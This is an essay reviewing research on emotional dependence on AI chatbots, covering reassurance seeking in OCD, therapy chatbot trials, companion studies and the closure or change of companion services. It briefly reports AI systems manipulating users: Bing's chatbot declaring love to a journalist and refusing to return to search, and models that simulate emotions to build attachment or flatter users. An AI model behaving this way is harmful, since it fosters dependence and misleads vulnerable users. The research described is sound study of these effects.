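People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted thoughts that cause anxiety, and they feel driven to do things that relieve it. Many ask for reassurance. For example, a woman worries that she has left the gas on and asks her husband, who says he saw her turn it off. Her anxiety falls, which makes her more likely to ask again. Then she has a new doubt, perhaps about whether he was looking at the right knob. Because she always asks, she never finds out that the anxiety would have passed without an answer.

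Repeated checking can also weaken the confidence it is meant to restore. In *Repeated Checking Causes Memory Distrust*, van den Hout and Kindt (2003) had healthy volunteers operate and check a gas stove on a computer screen. After many checks, people remembered the last one about as accurately as others did, but the memory felt less vivid and they trusted it less. The experiment tested checking, not asking, and the volunteers didn't have OCD.

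In exposure and response prevention, the standard psychological treatment for OCD, people face the doubt without doing what usually relieves it. The woman's husband might agree with her and her therapist to stop answering questions about the gas and instead say something supportive about how hard the waiting is. He would still answer questions that aren't part of the OCD.

A chatbot makes it easy to keep asking the same question, which is the pattern this treatment tries to break. A husband gets tired or irritated by the sixth time she asks, and his reaction, though unpleasant, shows her that she is repeating herself. A chatbot can answer the thirtieth time as patiently as the first, and in slightly different words, which gives her new details to doubt. If she starts a new conversation each time, it may have no record of the earlier ones. The limit on emotional memory that Shi and colleagues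 propose would make the repetition harder to detect.

In the survey by Milton and colleagues, dependence was associated with frequent use but not with long sessions. Reassurance seeking would appear in a usage log as frequent short visits, but ordinary use can look the same, so the log alone isn't enough to identify it. A better sign is that someone repeats a question after getting a clear answer, even though they have no new information.

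An assistant that sees this could answer the question properly once. If the user asked again, it could point out the repetition and offer to help her wait before deciding whether to ask a third time. It should be more cautious about refusing to answer, because a parent who asks again about a child's fever may have noticed a new symptom, and a user with OCD who hasn't agreed to treatment may feel abandoned and open another chatbot. Refusing to reassure works in therapy as part of a plan that the patient understands and has accepted.

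The case against endless reassurance from chatbots rests mainly on what therapists know about reassurance from people. The case is strong for someone with OCD who asks the same question all evening, but it doesn't justify treating everyone who wants comfort as a patient. Most people who ask whether an email sounded rude are satisfied with one answer.

### Therapy chatbots after the programme ends

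Therapy chatbots can reduce symptoms of depression while people use them. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, found a reduction of 0.40 standard deviations in depression at the end of the programme, based on ten studies. In eight studies of anxiety, the difference from the comparison groups was close to zero, so there may be little benefit for anxiety that could last after people stop using the chatbots.

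Longer programmes don't clearly work better. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (2026) reports a reduction in depression of 0.49 standard deviations for programmes of up to four weeks and 0.78 for those of nine to sixteen weeks, but the difference between programme lengths could have been due to chance. Chatbots that followed fixed rules did about as well as those based on AI.

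The first trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI also measured people some weeks after the main programme. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau et al., 2025) covers 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 received a four-week programme with Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, and the rest went on a waiting list.

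After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting list group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. The gap between the groups was about the same at both times, which is encouraging. But the waiting list group also kept improving, so some of the Therabot group's later improvement would probably have happened without Therabot.

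Four weeks is a short time to look for relapse. Hollon and colleagues followed people for two years, and many of those who became depressed again had been well for months. The Therabot trial also can't show whether people had learned a skill. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), participants felt they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a professional, so some may have improved because they felt heard. A stricter test would cut off access completely and record whether people moved to another chatbot and how they handled a new difficulty.

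Trials of older computer programmes that teach CBT through lessons and exercises have followed users for longer. *Internet and Computer-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety and Depression*, a meta-analysis of trials with adolescents and young adults, includes three that measured depression 6 to 12 months after treatment. Young people who had used the programmes were still less depressed than those who'd had no active treatment, by 0.27 standard deviations (95% interval 0.09 to 0.45). The effect is small, equivalent to about one more person benefiting for every seven treated, but it shows that software can have a lasting benefit. These programmes ended after a fixed course of lessons, unlike an assistant that someone can talk to every night.

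Kelly and colleagues write that some users' depressive symptoms returned after the sudden discontinuation of Woebot, an earlier chatbot that taught CBT through short scripted conversations. This claim needs correcting. They cite Woebot's original trial, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), which randomly assigned 70 students to two weeks with Woebot or to an e-book about depression. At the end, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on a 0-to-27 depression questionnaire, and the e-book group averaged 13.7.

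Fitzpatrick and colleagues took no measurements after that. They list this as a limitation and say they can't tell whether the gains lasted, so their trial provides no evidence that symptoms came back. Kelly and colleagues caution elsewhere in their article that symptoms may return after a service ends because of an ordinary relapse, the loss of support, or a benefit that was never going to last. A booster session might help with a relapse, but if the benefit was never going to last, the designer would have to change what the chatbot teaches.

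## Does using an assistant create emotional dependence?

A shopkeeper who asks his assistant to calm him down every night may have come to need it after a year of doing so, or he may have been anxious and had little company before he started. If use itself creates emotional dependence, developers should guard against it for everyone, including people who feel fine. If heavy use mostly attracts people who are already in difficulty, making the assistant less comforting may take away support without resolving their difficulties.

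Both explanations could be true, even for the same man. The two are hard to tell apart because people who choose to confide in a chatbot differ from people who don't. Researchers therefore learn most from experiments that randomly assign what each person uses.

### A month of talking to ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode and a kind of conversation. The modes were text, a neutral voice, and an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. For the conversations, one group could talk about anything, another got a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for, and the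 third got a daily impersonal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence. Their dependence scale runs from 1 to 5 and covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Participants averaged only 1.45 at the first measurement. That measurement came after a week of use, so the trial would miss any dependence that formed in the first few days.

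Fang and colleagues' March 2025 paper reports some differences between the randomly assigned groups. People who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People given personal prompts ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also less dependent. One would expect them to be more dependent if confiding in a chatbot made people need it.

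These differences come from an analysis that adjusts for how long people talked, which makes them weaker evidence. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people who typed averaged 4.4. Comparing people who talked equally long therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, who may differ in other ways. In an abstract on the Media Lab's website, Fang and colleagues report detecting no significant effects of the experimental conditions. The safest conclusion is that neither the mode nor the topic made much difference to dependence within four weeks.

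In the trial's best-known result, people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and with more problematic use, and they spent less time with other people. These associations remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But the trial didn't assign anyone to talk for longer, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to ChatGPT for half an hour a night and feel lonelier by the fourth week because of the breakup. Cases like his could produce the same association even if the conversations helped.

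The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across all the groups, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

### Whom people say they would rather talk to

Shi and colleagues report how people's stated preference for discussing personal issues with a human or an AI changed between the start and end of the same trial.

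| Daily conversations | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Impersonal | Little change | Little change |

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the contrast between the groups is better evidence of cause than the association with time. All three groups spent a month with the same chatbot, so familiarity with it can't easily explain why only two changed. Nobody told the open-ended group to discuss anything personal, yet their preference for AI rose almost as much as the personal group's.

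What people say they prefer in a questionnaire may not match what they do, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. A woman who says she would now rather discuss her marriage with ChatGPT may still ring her sister when her husband moves out. People who have just completed 28 days of set conversations may also guess what the researchers hope to hear.

Even if the answers are accurate, preferring AI is not the same as depending on it. Shi and colleagues think people find AI more supportive than they expected and reasonably update their beliefs. In this trial, preference and dependence even seem to have diverged. The personal group's preferences moved furthest toward AI, but the March 2025 analysis showed that group to be less dependent than the open-ended one. Shi and colleagues are more worried about the possibility that, over years, people who confide in AI will put less into their friendships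 and then have fewer friends to confide in. A month-long trial is too short to test that.

### Wanting an assistant more and liking it less

People with severe gambling or drug problems can go on seeking something that they enjoy less and less. Psychologists who study addiction call the enjoyment *liking* and the urge to seek more *wanting*. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether an AI that tries to befriend people can have a similar effect. Most of the researchers worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

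They needed a way to vary how hard the AI tried. While a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. A *steering vector* is a further list that researchers can add to these in order to push the model's replies toward some trait. If h is the model's internal representation and v is the vector for relationship-seeking, the altered model uses

h′ = h + λv

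where λ (lambda) sets the dose. At λ = 1 the model, Llama-3.1-70B, joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have lived through things and showed an interest in building a bond. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

The main trial included 2,028 adults chosen to resemble the UK population. They talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes. The table shows the average effects of version and topic.

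| Difference in points out of 100 | Relationship-seeking versus relationship-avoiding AI | Emotional versus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found it | +7.4 | +0.6 |
| How helpful people found it | +0.2 | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Wanting to bring it problems and acting on its advice | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

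The differences of 0.2 and 0.6 could easily be chance. The others are modest, but they are effects of what the researchers assigned.

Over time, people liked relationship-seeking AI less but wanted it more. In the first conversation, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had warmed to the more formal versions. To gauge wanting, the researchers asked each week how sad people felt when the conversations ended. This sadness was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI. It grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and a little faster with the warmer ones. Most of the growth came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

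At the end, people could take extra time to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. People in a second trial, who had talked to the AI only once, were about half as likely to say goodbye a month later. However, the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's liking and wanting changed. Both rose in 45% of people and fell in 18%. In 14%, liking rose without wanting. In the remaining 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which they treat as a sign that dependency is forming.

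The 23% figure needs careful reading. Wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both. The profile also depends on the direction of change, so someone whose sadness rose slightly from a low level could fit it and still forget the AI within a week.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person developed the profile for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The difference was about one in 11 when people who had emotional conversations with relationship-seeking versions were compared with people who discussed politics with avoiding versions. Most people who fitted the profile would therefore probably have done so with an avoiding version too.

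Relationship-seeking AI made people feel a little better straight after a conversation, but after a month it had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who had discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The political conversations may have done people some good. People in the emotional group ended up about as well as people in the second trial who had talked to the AI only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

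### Compared with doing something else

Neither trial randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot. They can show whether one kind of conversation affects people differently from another, but not how the effects of a month of conversation compare with those of a month of reading or seeing friends. Other experiments have made such comparisons, mostly measuring loneliness.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) reports that loneliness fell both after single sessions and in a seven-day study with a control condition. Longer or stricter comparisons have been less favourable. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which Li, Folk and colleagues randomly assigned university students to interact with a supportive chatbot, interact with another student picked at random, or keep a journal.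 Loneliness fell most among those who interacted with another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes another trial, which found that using a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. People may miss any daily habit they develop during a study, so some of the sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured may have little to do with AI. The trial with word games also found that people who wanted social connection were more inclined to see the chatbot as humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. A chatbot can therefore affect some people even when its average effect is zero.

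### Which comes first

Repeated surveys of the same people can run for much longer than most trials. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. They asked how emotionally isolated people had felt and how often they had used chatbots socially, such as for regular chats or advice on life decisions.

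People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. So the shopkeeper's bad year could have led him to use the assistant, and using it could then have made his next year slightly worse.

The evidence that chatbot use makes people more isolated is weaker than the evidence that isolated people turn to chatbots. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection. Dunn's explanation is that the broader measure captures a stable view of oneself, which a few months with a chatbot would hardly change. The single-question result may also be a fluke, and Folk and Dunn urge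 caution because their analyses were exploratory.

Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, adds that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use in any given survey, and average use didn't change significantly over the year. If social use regularly led people to use chatbots more, the average should have risen, unless others cut back by as much.

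In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people with a stronger attachment to chatbots. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the app intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship and share personal matters with it by the second survey. This fits the idea that use deepens over time, but 108 of the 439 had stopped using the app.

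Zhang and colleagues found no direct link between heavy companion use at the start and lower wellbeing a year later. They did find a tiny indirect link, in which early use predicted later use, and later use went with lower wellbeing. Someone whose early use was one standard deviation above average would be about 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing by this route. The researchers think the main reason is that people who use companions more spend less time with others in person.

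That explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm the order of events, because it measured later use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same follow-up survey. A man who lost his job in the spring might be seeing fewer people, feeling worse and talking to Character.AI more by the autumn. The title's claim that sustained AI companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing is stronger than these results allow.

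*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-survey study, reports that students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third. Feeling supported by chatbots also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness. Chatbot support might therefore comfort a shy student at first but later make it harder for them to join conversations. This remains a hypothesis because the statistical model that would best have separated changes within a student from lasting differences between students failed to produce a usable result.

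### People who may be at greater risk

Averages could hide a serious effect on a small group, such as people with few friends, but the evidence about them conflicts. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), users with small social networks who turn to AI companions for emotional support have lower wellbeing. But *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that, in a sample of older people in Guangzhou, those who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, and the difference was larger for people with fewer human connections. It also reports that among the people who used AI this way, the more emotionally dependent ones were lonelier.

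Differences in users' situations may be enough to explain the conflicting findings. A widow in Guangzhou who chats to an assistant over breakfast is in a different situation from a student who tells Character.AI what he tells nobody else. The Guangzhou study also measured people only once, so it can't show whether chatting made them less lonely or whether less lonely people were more willing to chat.

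Fang and colleagues found other possible signs of risk. People who had used companion apps before the trial were more dependent on ChatGPT by the end, as were people who trusted it more or saw it as a friend. The researchers measured trust and friendship only at the end, so both could have been results of dependence. The trial can't have caused earlier use of companion apps, but that use could be a sign that someone becomes attached to things easily.

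### Cases that reach the news

Severe cases are too rare for most trials to detect, so researchers also study reported incidents. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used two public databases of AI incidents that caused harm or controversy. From 3,754 records, they kept 695 in which something went wrong between a deployed AI system and a person using or encountering it, and sorted these into 12 kinds of failure. In one example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him and that he didn't love his wife, and for two hours he couldn't get it to return to ordinary searches.

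Databases like these can't show how many users become dependent. Both rely on published reports, and a journalist is more likely to write about a teenager who died than about a man who loses two hours' sleep a night. They also don't count the millions of people whose conversations ended without incident. The reported cases are good evidence that grave outcomes occur, and they give developers something specific to prevent. But it's hard to tell from them whether the chatbot caused the outcome, because nobody knows how the same person would have fared without it.

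Accounts by users have similar strengths and limits. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used language models to sort posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. They found 176 posts mainly about addiction, dependency or displaced relationships, and 153 about relapse, recovery and support. People who describe relapses have tried to stop and failed, which suggests more than a preference for using chatbots. But a forum on chatbot addiction attracts people who already think they are addicted. In one post that the researchers summarize, a person describes about a year of addiction during a period of isolation and personal stress, so even a first-hand account can leave it unclear whether the addiction or the isolation and stress came first.

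### Whether addiction is the right word

*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) rejects the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". Critics of the idea point out that there is little evidence of people suffering serious consequences or becoming unable to function. Without such evidence, researchers risk labelling an ordinary habit a disorder.

The sceptics have a strong case because of how researchers measure dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that many questionnaires adapt older ones about smartphones, social media or the internet. Others include questions about craving and withdrawal that may not separate emotional dependence from needing a tool. The translator would probably agree that she feels lost when her assistant is down on the day of a deadline. That answer might raise her score as much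 as the shopkeeper's, even though she needs the assistant for her invoices rather than for comfort, as he does.

Researchers also use "addiction" and "attachment" loosely. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another review, cites a study that defines addiction to generative AI as an excessive attachment that people find hard to stop. This definition makes attachment part of addiction, so a questionnaire based on it can't show whether someone has one without the other. The distinction matters because a clinician might advise a person with an addiction to stop, while someone attached to an AI companion because they have nobody else may first need human company.

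The quality of the research is also a problem. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, assessed 22 empirical studies of dependence on conversational AI and related problems, and judged that 16 gave weaker evidence and six gave moderate evidence. Yan selected and graded the studies alone, so another reader might have chosen or graded them differently.

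Kirk and colleagues' results also differ from the usual pattern of addiction, in which larger doses of a drug typically produce stronger dependence. Attachment to their AI was greatest at a moderate dose, around λ = 0.5, and at λ = 1 the AI put people off. Few people in the trial seem to have lost control of anything.

The sceptics are right that nobody has established a distinct disorder, but a designer can act without a diagnosis. A man who can't sleep when the service is down depends on it in the ordinary sense, whether or not a psychiatrist would call him an addict. The questionnaires' weakness is also a reason to avoid confident reassurance, because a scale that can't distinguish the translator from the shopkeeper could miss his dependence as easily as it could wrongly classify her as dependent.

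### Should an assistant become more distant with heavy users?

Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could be designed to become more emotionally distant as someone spends more time with it, and to encourage them to see other people. This would be a form of fading that uses time spent as the signal to withdraw.

Fang and colleagues' proposal relies on an association between time spent with the chatbot and loneliness. Their trial didn't randomly assign that time, so it can't establish that longer use caused the loneliness. Folk and Dunn's surveys suggest that people use chatbots more after they have become lonelier. If so, an assistant that becomes less warm as use rises would often do so at a person's worst moment. The trial gives another reason for caution. Among people who used the chatbot for longer, those given a neutral voice that was more professional and less empathetic had more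 problematic use and spent less time with others than those who typed.

The case for changing how assistants behave with everyone is stronger because it rests on experimental evidence. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, simulated emotion and attempts at friendship increased users' attachment without making the assistant more helpful or detectably improving users' health. Developers could remove these behaviors without users losing anything that the researchers measured, apart from some enjoyment that was already fading. Kirk and colleagues also compared 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The later ones sought relationships more, and the typical 2025 model behaved like the trial's model at λ = 0.28, not far below the setting that produced the most attachment, so developers have room to reduce this behavior.

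The expected benefit for any one person is small, and most people would notice no difference. But across hundreds of millions of users, it is worth having one fewer person in every 23 show an early sign of dependency. In the same researchers' survey, a third of UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. Dunn says that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm people who are severely lonely, and a trial of the general population can't settle it.

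An assistant can stop pretending to have feelings without becoming cold. Of the people who said goodbye to the most distant version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions.

An assistant can also direct people toward others while it helps them. Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half used the AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The shopkeeper's assistant could spend ten minutes tonight helping him plan how to open tomorrow's call to his supplier, without being any less kind.

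## What happens when help ends, and how an ending can be planned

The shopkeeper's nightly conversations with his assistant could end because he has learned to calm himself down, or because the company closes the service. Psychotherapists see both kinds of ending, and researchers have studied how patients react to them.

### How therapy ends

Rabinowitz and colleagues reviewed 67 studies of individual therapy with adults. They distinguish forced endings from mutual ones, which the therapist and patient agree on, and from ones where the patient just stops coming. How common each kind is depends on the setting. In one study, 66% of endings were mutual and about 25% resulted from outside events. In a university setting, only 31% were mutual, and 34.5% resulted from outside events such as graduation.

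Patients tend to express more positive than negative feelings as therapy ends. Those who have reached their goals often feel proud, although people leaving a long psychoanalysis may also grieve for the relationship. After forced endings, patients more often feel regret and think they still need treatment. When the therapist ends therapy, patients are more likely to feel hurt and angry. Patients whose therapists stopped replying without explanation felt frustrated, anxious and resentful, and often wondered whether they had done something wrong, though these feelings faded with time.

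Therapists who report a successful final phase also report better results overall. But most of this evidence is correlational, so good outcomes may cause good endings rather than the reverse. A woman who no longer has panic attacks can easily look back on her progress with pride in her last session, while a man who is still depressed may cancel his last two appointments.

A German study shows how hard it is to separate the two. Altmann, Thielemann and colleagues (2018), in *Outpatient Psychotherapy Improves Symptoms and Reduces Health Care Costs*, followed 584 outpatients. The 389 who finished as planned improved by about one standard deviation on measures of depression, anxiety, stress and physical symptoms. Depression improved by 0.43 standard deviations in people who stopped early for reasons such as moving house, and by 0.37 in those who stopped early for reasons such as a poor fit with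 their therapist.

Those who finished had also attended more sessions, about 28 on average, compared with 16 and 13 in the other two groups. They may have improved more because they had more sessions, or stayed longer because the sessions were helping. These figures don't show what a better last session would have added. But people who left early did improve somewhat, so an unplanned ending doesn't necessarily undo the benefit of therapy.

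### Preparing for the last session

Therapists differ in how much time they spend on the ending. In the review by Rabinowitz and colleagues, one study found that planned endings took about 8% of the treatment and another found about 17%, which would be one or two weeks of a twelve-week course. These are the only two studies on the question, and neither shows how much time is best.

CBT therapists usually space out sessions toward the end, from every two weeks to once a month, then once a quarter and finally twice a year. This lets them correct problems while the patient is mostly coping alone. In one study, therapists and patients reached the decision to stop by talking it over and trying breaks or longer gaps between sessions, rather than by applying fixed criteria. They often discussed the possibility of starting again.

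Even when an end date has been agreed, help often continues past it. In one study, 41% of cases ran past the date because the patient hadn't reached their goals, had mixed feelings about stopping or had got worse.

The end of therapy is also not always final. Up to 78% of therapists tell patients that they can come back. In one study, two-thirds of patients got in touch again within three years, mainly about issues related to the ending. Some came for a short visit, while others phoned or wrote. Designers who counted every return to an assistant as a failure would be applying a stricter standard than therapists do.

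This research has limitations that call for caution when applying it to AI. Much of it is more than a decade old, and many of the therapists were trainees. The reviewers didn't grade the quality of the studies, and they left out studies of specific groups such as people with borderline personality disorder, who often find endings particularly hard. The research may therefore be least informative about the users who would be most upset to lose an assistant.

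### Setting a time limit from the start

A therapist can agree with a patient at the outset that treatment will last a set number of sessions, such as sixteen. According to a meta-analysis that Altmann and colleagues cite, about 22% of patients drop out of therapy on average, and the risk is higher when treatment has no set length. This may be because patients work harder when they can see the end, or because they prefer a short treatment, according to Kelly and colleagues.

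The lower dropout may have causes other than the deadline. Patients also drop out less when therapists follow a manual or work in a university programme, and therapies with a time limit may more often have these features. A short treatment also leaves less time to drop out. And patients who stay until the end don't necessarily get better.

Time limits can make endings harder. Søndergaard, Juul and colleagues (2023), in *Mentalizing the therapist*, interviewed seven Danish therapists whose clinic had introduced a 20-week version of a 14-month treatment for borderline personality disorder. Most were reluctant about the change, and they found endings more challenging in the short version. One saw an advantage in that patients didn't develop the dependence that staff in the long groups had to "work very deliberately to dismantle".

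Seven interviews show what therapists think but don't measure how patients fared. Søndergaard and colleagues also cite a review of trials that found no link between the intensity of treatment and its results. That comparison was indirect, so the best length of treatment remains unclear.

### When a company closes or changes a companion

Soulmate, an app for creating AI companions, closed in September 2023 with about a week's warning to users, according to Al-Sibai, in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks of Syracuse University asked 58 users about the closure in the days before and after it. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. Many had worked out with the companion how to handle the closure, and most saved its personality so that they could recreate it in another app instead of getting used to being without it.

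Companies can also change a companion without closing it. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after a major update to each. Replika's February 2023 update abruptly ended erotic role play, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less flattering than the model it replaced.

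| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

The mood changed more on the Replika forum. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 before releasing it, while Replika's users had no warning, so advance notice might explain the difference. But people also go to Replika specifically for intimate relationships, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

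De Freitas and colleagues counted posts rather than people, so if contented users said nothing while upset ones posted every day, the counts would overstate how upset the forum's members were. The mental health figures apply only to posts about loss, and someone who writes "depressed" online may not have depression. De Freitas expects the average user to react less strongly than people who post on these forums.

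Many ChatGPT users protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, an older model, and the company brought it back as an option. The Decoder reported that OpenAI later scheduled the model's final shutdown for 13 February 2026. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. People objected to losing a tool they relied on and a companion they considered irreplaceable. Whether they had a choice also affected how they judged the change.

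In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied 30 closures and changes on 19 platforms. Immediately after these events, people on the platforms' Reddit forums expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts than the researchers' model predicted. On several measures, the increase was larger when users lost more of what had sustained the relationship and when the company did less to help them with the transition, for example by letting them export their data.

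These results probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary update. When users kept access to their companion after a change, Do and colleagues included the change only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly. The study is therefore more useful for comparing harmful changes than for estimating how often changes cause harm.

### What might make the loss easier

The best evidence that warning people helps comes from an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues summarize. People who knew that an immersive interaction with an AI was about to end felt less loss than people whose interaction ended suddenly, and the difference was greater among people who were more attached. Losing a companion after two years could be very different, but this result doesn't depend on comparing one company's customers with another's.

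Who decides to end the relationship may also matter. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied posts from five Reddit communities about relationships with AI. People who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure than people whose companion had changed or disappeared. Those who thought a change might be reversible often got stuck trying to fix it. By bringing back GPT-4o for a while, OpenAI may have been kind to the model's users, but it also gave them a reason to keep hoping.

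People who choose to leave may simply have been more ready, and some still grieve. One man deleted a role-play app because he was spending more and more time in its world, away from his wife and children. He wrote afterwards that he felt empty and broken, even though he knew the character was only code.

Moving an AI companion to another service is difficult. China's final rules on AI companionship took effect on 15 July 2026 and ban services that induce emotional dependence. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reports that Alibaba's Qwen responded by closing its companion feature at once, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang.

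Even with three months to prepare, some users couldn't carry on as before. One woman had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a character based on her former boyfriend. She moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a new version on another platform, but neither felt the same. Another user, who wrote stories with her characters, gave up on Maoxiang because it had advertisements and the characters kept slipping out of their roles.

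These few interviews were with people who were unhappy about the ban, so they can't show how most users reacted. But they show that people can remain dependent on a service after it ends. The woman with the 35,000 messages said she would gladly pay if Doubao brought the feature back.

When a therapist leaves and a colleague takes over, patients find the change easier if the two therapists meet, and some are more anxious if they don't, according to Rabinowitz and colleagues. Doubao's users had reason to worry about a similar move to Maoxiang, because the two services' servers weren't connected. A company could partly ease such a move by letting people try the new version while the old one still works, so that they can correct what has gone missing.

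### Character.AI's teenagers and its bankruptcy

Character.AI has tried something like a taper. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company first limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks.

This gave teenagers time to prepare, but the schedule didn't depend on how they were coping. It was the same for someone who used the app out of boredom and someone who had no other confidant. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a Berkeley bioethics professor warned that some teenagers might harm themselves when they lost access. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban necessary, but note that several users called it "absolute hell".

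Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December, it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its app, brand and AI models, at over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The buyer intends to keep the service running. Users' information will move with the service, so they can still reach their accounts, characters and past conversations.

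The sale doesn't include under-18 accounts or their data. In its statement, the company doesn't say whether it will delete those records, or whether teenagers can first save a copy of what they wrote. The bankruptcy court must also approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. Character.AI expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

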